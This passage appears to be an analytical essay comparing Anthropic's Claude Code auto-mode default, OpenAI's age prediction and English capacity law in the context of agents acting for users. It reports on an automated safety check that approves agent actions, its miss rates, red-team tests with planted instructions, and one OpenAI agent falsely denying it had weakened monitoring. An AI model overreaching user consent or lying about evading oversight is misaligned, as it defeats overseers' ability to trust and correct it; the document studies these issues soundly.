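A developer who hands research to an AI system chooses how much to hand over, but for many users of ordinary agents, the seller makes much of that choice by setting the defaults. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the default in Claude Code so that an automated check, instead of the user, approves the agent's actions, citing the experiment in which most testers approved a dangerous command.

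### A new default for Claude Code

Anthropic announced on August 7 that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions would start in "auto mode". The change took effect on August 14, as Hall (2026) reports in *PSA*. In auto mode, a second AI model checks the agent's proposed actions and blocks those it considers dangerous. When an action is blocked, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

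Anyone can use a keyboard shortcut or a menu to return to approving actions by hand. Users who had set their own default kept it, though some who had chosen a different setting were asked once whether to switch. Enterprise customers and those who used Claude through its programming interface or a cloud provider had to opt in at first, so that their administrators could review the change. Anthropic planned to make auto mode the default for them too.

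On October 22, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would get an email before the change reached their organizations. According to Anthropic, the version of Claude that works in a web browser still offers a manual mode that asks before each action.

The October change affects people who have never written code. But Anthropic's published test results are for Claude Code, so they do not show how the check compares with a person who is about to let an agent answer her sister's email.

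### What Anthropic gains, and what supports its decision

Anthropic sells agents, which are more useful to its customers if they stop less often. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a company article, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Anthropic also says that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Those customers chose auto mode, so they may already have differed from the others, and counting pull requests doesn't measure their quality.

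The evidence for the decision is still better than companies usually publish about a default setting. In the experiment, the check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 percent), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only six that the check would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943. Adding human approval to the check made little difference, at least with these testers, who had nothing of their own to lose.

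Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect who used which.

Two outside organizations tested the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked it with invented cases of dangerous behaviour, and the share it missed fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic made improvements. Trajectory Labs tried to trick three Claude models through planted instructions, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no check, so that result is mostly due to the models. Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not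 keep them safe, but he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims.

Anthropic also advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems a business runs on). Some customers in Vorwerck's article go further. A manager at the health company Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro reads Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. Like the students who wanted to see the email to their professor before it was sent, they want to control what an agent says to other people in their name. Their reservations are more informative than their praise because Anthropic picked these customers to promote auto mode.

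### A judgment about attention

Anthropic did not find that its users lacked capacity. A finding of incapacity concerns one person and one decision. Anthropic compared its check with a group of testers and changed the setting for everyone who had not set their own. Its customers can still authorize whatever they could before, and they can take the approvals back in a second.

The change nevertheless moved a decision away from them. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says the second model "reviews actions instead of you". Before August, users who never changed the settings decided whether a risky command would run, but now they leave that decision to a model, perhaps without having thought about it.

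Careful users have the most to lose from auto mode. In March, when it was optional, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* called it "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. It was meant for people who were already skipping the approvals, and for tasks where careful review was not worth the effort. Five months later, it became the default for careful reviewers too. The average result may justify a default, but an assessor applying capacity law could not judge one patient by the average performance of a ward.

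Auto mode also overrides some permissions users have explicitly granted. Many had written rules broad enough to approve nearly any command in advance, and auto mode suspends those rules while it is on. It is also designed never to approve sending a user's secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. Someone who wrote a broad rule because she was tired of approving commands is probably safer with auto mode, but the company is correcting her choice as well as sparing her interruptions.

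The weakest point in Anthropic's case is its choice of comparison. The testers saw the existing kind of request, and Anthropic reports no comparison with one that makes clear what the user would lose. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether Anthropic needed to replace the users or the requests.

### How OpenAI decides who is an adult

OpenAI judges users individually. Since January 2026, it has used a model to estimate whether the owner of a ChatGPT account is under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long the account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how usage changes over time and what age the owner gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists general conversation topics.

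If the model predicts that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT applies its protections for teenagers. These reduce content such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play and depictions of self-harm, and may limit some features. OpenAI applies the same protections when it is unsure of a user's age. The account stays open and shows no advertisements.

If an updated prediction moves an adult into the teenage version, they receive an email and a prompt to verify their age. They send a live selfie, an identity document or both to an outside company, Persona, which deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the images. If Persona confirms that the user is an adult, ChatGPT removes the protections and stops predicting their age. Verification is not open to every account, though OpenAI says adults moved in this way can use it at any time.

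Neither of OpenAI's descriptions gives an error rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. ChatGPT has about 100 million users under 18 each week, so that rate would mean about 12 million minors misclassified. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes the opposite error, with adult subscribers stuck in the teenage version, but gives no rate. It also quotes a Reddit user who threatened to delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie.

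Making one of these errors rarer generally makes the other more common. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI puts teenagers' safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. If the model is unsure about an adult, that adult must therefore prove their age. English law, by contrast, presumes that an adult has capacity until somebody shows otherwise.

Reversing the burden of proof is easier to defend for age than for capacity. A passport can prove someone's age, and an adult wrongly treated as a minor loses little while waiting for a correction. If a company used similar signals, such as sleepless nights and long conversations about a dead relative, to estimate whether a user was in Ms. A's condition, it might have noticed her before the hospital did. But it would also flag people who were grieving or worked nights, and they would have to persuade the company that they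 were well without a document to prove it. If the company relied only on how fluently people explained themselves, it might also have believed Ms. A.

### Keeping interested people out of the assessment

English law does not leave it to an attorney to say that the donor understood a lasting power of attorney. Somebody else has to certify that the donor understands its purpose and the extent of the authority, and that nobody is using fraud or undue pressure. Regulations made in 2007 bar several kinds of people from giving this certificate, including:

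- the attorney
- relatives of the donor or the attorney
- business partners and employees of either
- the owner and staff of a care home where the donor lives

The rule excludes these people because they might gain from the appointment and nobody can easily check afterwards whether they judged fairly. It applies even though they may be honest and some know the donor better than any solicitor could. The same principle would bar a company from certifying that a customer understood the agent it was selling her.

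Doctors seldom make money by finding a patient incapable, but they do have a recommendation to defend. Burton and colleagues say that doctors are far more likely to find a patient capable if the patient agrees with them. Their only source is an article about patients who refuse an assessment, so the claim needs better evidence. *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence* (MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey by Hermann, Trachsel and Biller-Andorno in which doctors' personal values shaped their judgments of capacity. It also cites work by Garrett and colleagues showing that the burden of unnecessary assessments falls disproportionately on racial minorities.

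Hospitals have a partial remedy. A treating doctor often consults an ethics committee, the head of the service or psychiatrists who specialize in capacity before overriding a patient who lacks capacity. These people may work for the same hospital, but they did not recommend the treatment.

A company can also ask for a second opinion and ignore it. OpenAI planned an "adult mode" that would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, using age prediction to keep children out. According to The Decoder, its advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026, after OpenAI had said it would go ahead regardless. OpenAI postponed the launch indefinitely in March, saying it wanted to work on other products first and also citing internal concerns and technical problems. The board may have had some influence, but it had no power to stop the launch.

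The outside testers of auto mode had a narrower job than a second doctor. They examined how well the check works but not whether people could do better with clearer requests.

### Two opposite findings that both help the seller

A company that sells agents gains if people accept that its users are capable. Each valid permission lets the agent do more, and a customer who understood what she agreed to has less to complain about. But the company can also gain if people believe users are too unreliable to supervise the agent, because the agent can then work longer without stopping. It could tell the same customer that she is capable of deciding to hand over her mailbox and too careless to check the replies.

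A company could be right to call its customers both capable and inattentive. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had an ability that most of them did not use. The bias is hard to detect because each finding may be well supported, even though both leave the agent with more freedom.

A company's response to evidence is more revealing when the evidence supports a change that would cost the company money. Evidence that people approve dangerous commands could support letting a model approve commands instead, but it could equally support a delay before irreversible actions, or an agent that does less. Anthropic did accept some drawbacks. It stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing the check uses, and the check blocks some actions that customers would have allowed. But Anthropic chose the remedy that also made its product faster, and it designed the comparison that favoured that remedy.

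OpenAI's interests also conflict. It can earn more from users it counts as adults, because it shows no advertisements on accounts it treats as teenagers', and its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly suggested that erotic content would increase revenue. But a scandal involving children would be very expensive, which gives it a reason to count doubtful users as teenagers. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a company's interests alone which way its judgments lean. Finding out requires measuring how often OpenAI mistakes teenagers for adults and adults for teenagers, and OpenAI has the data to do so.

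An independent body could rerun Anthropic's experiment to compare the existing requests, clearer ones and the automated check. If the body chose the dangerous commands and published the results whatever they were, users would have much better grounds for accepting the default. They would also learn how much of the supervision they could sensibly keep.

### Whether AI could assess capacity more fairly

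Sellers and doctors are both biased, but an AI assessor that learned from local data would bring back much of the problem. Burton and colleagues hoped in 2019 that AI would be less inclined than doctors to treat disagreement as incapacity, and suggested that it might learn mainly from such data to judge whether a person's wishes were reasonable. A system that learned what most people in a town consider reasonable would probably give a lower capacity rating to the Christian Scientist who refuses treatment, whom value neutrality is supposed to protect.

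MacIntyre and colleagues give AI a more modest role. It could screen patients' records for cases that need a closer look, or warn a psychiatrist that in most similar cases an assessment made no difference to the patient's care. It might also help find out why a patient is struggling. If he lacks information, the doctor can explain the treatment again, and if he has a cognitive problem, she can look for a cause. Finding the reason would be useful for agents too, because Ruth and Martin gave the same wrong answer about false bills for different reasons. MacIntyre and colleagues add that people assess capacity so inconsistently that an AI would not have to be very good to help.

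Their main worry is that there is no agreed record of who really had capacity, so a model would have to learn from doctors' past judgments, biases included. It might then magnify those biases and make them harder to see, because its answers would look objective. They cite a study by Gichoya and colleagues in which AI predicted patients' self-reported race from degraded medical images, which human experts often could not do. An assessment system could likewise use a patient's race without the doctor knowing.

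Patients may also not want an AI to assess them, and a person whose capacity is in doubt may be unable to give valid consent to the assessment. It is unclear when a doctor should overrule the system. If it had proved more accurate than doctors, overruling it could harm patients, but if doctors always deferred to it, nobody would be clearly responsible for its mistakes.

The paper is conceptual and does not test any system. Language models have improved greatly since 2023, so the paper's reasons for doubting what AI can do are weaker now, but there is still no record of correct answers. Researchers could give a model the interviews from Kim's study of Alzheimer's patients and compare its judgments with those of the five psychiatrists. A close match would show that the model could imitate the panel, but the comparison would count it as wrong whenever it correctly identified something the psychiatrists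 had missed. A more informative test would have the model predict which patients will be able to make the decision after a good explanation and a rest, and then check whether they can.

A test should also check for chatbots' tendency to agree with the person they are talking to, a bias that Burton and colleagues did not anticipate. Doctors may have the opposite problem of being too suspicious of people who disagree with them. When the man in the English case asked what mania was, ChatGPT described his asking as a sign of strength. A chatbot that responded this way when assessing capacity might pass anyone who sounded sure of himself, and a company that wanted more customers to qualify would have little reason to correct it.

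### An agent that assesses its own user

The conflict of interest is sharpest when the assessor is the system that the person is about to authorize. Auto mode is already a step towards this, since one Claude model approves what another proposes to do. The approving model has to judge what the user has authorized, though not whether she has the capacity to authorize it. Anthropic reported in March that the check had let through 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

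An agent could go further and question a woman about the six facts before she gives it access to her mailbox. It would have some advantages over a human assessor, because it is present when she decides, can check exactly which permissions it is requesting, and can explain false bills ten times without losing patience. It could also do this for millions of people, which no profession could.

But the agent would also be explaining itself, choosing the questions and marking her answers. If it wrongly told her that it always asks before sending an email, she would pass by repeating the mistake. This could easily happen, since one of OpenAI's agents falsely denied having weakened the company's monitoring. The agent could also influence her while assessing her. In the Singapore study, participants reversed nine of their 75 choices about resuscitation after reading the AI's reasons. English law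 would not let a human attorney certify his own appointment even if he had none of these faults.

The jobs can be divided so that the agent gives the explanation, an outside body writes the questions and the correct answers, and a person or another company's model marks the user's answers. The proposal to let a language model answer patients' questions about treatment also divides the jobs, since a doctor still confirms the consent. This would be excessive for a £10 limit on grocery bills, where a clear explanation would be enough. A person should probably do the marking when the agent would control someone's savings.

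If an agent has to act on its own assessment of a user, it should be able to use the result only to reduce its own authority. When the woman cannot explain what happens to an email after it is sent, the agent could offer to write drafts for her to approve. It should not be able to conclude from a good answer that she is ready to give it access to her bank account. Even the more cautious step limits what she can delegate, so she should be able to ask a person to review the decision.
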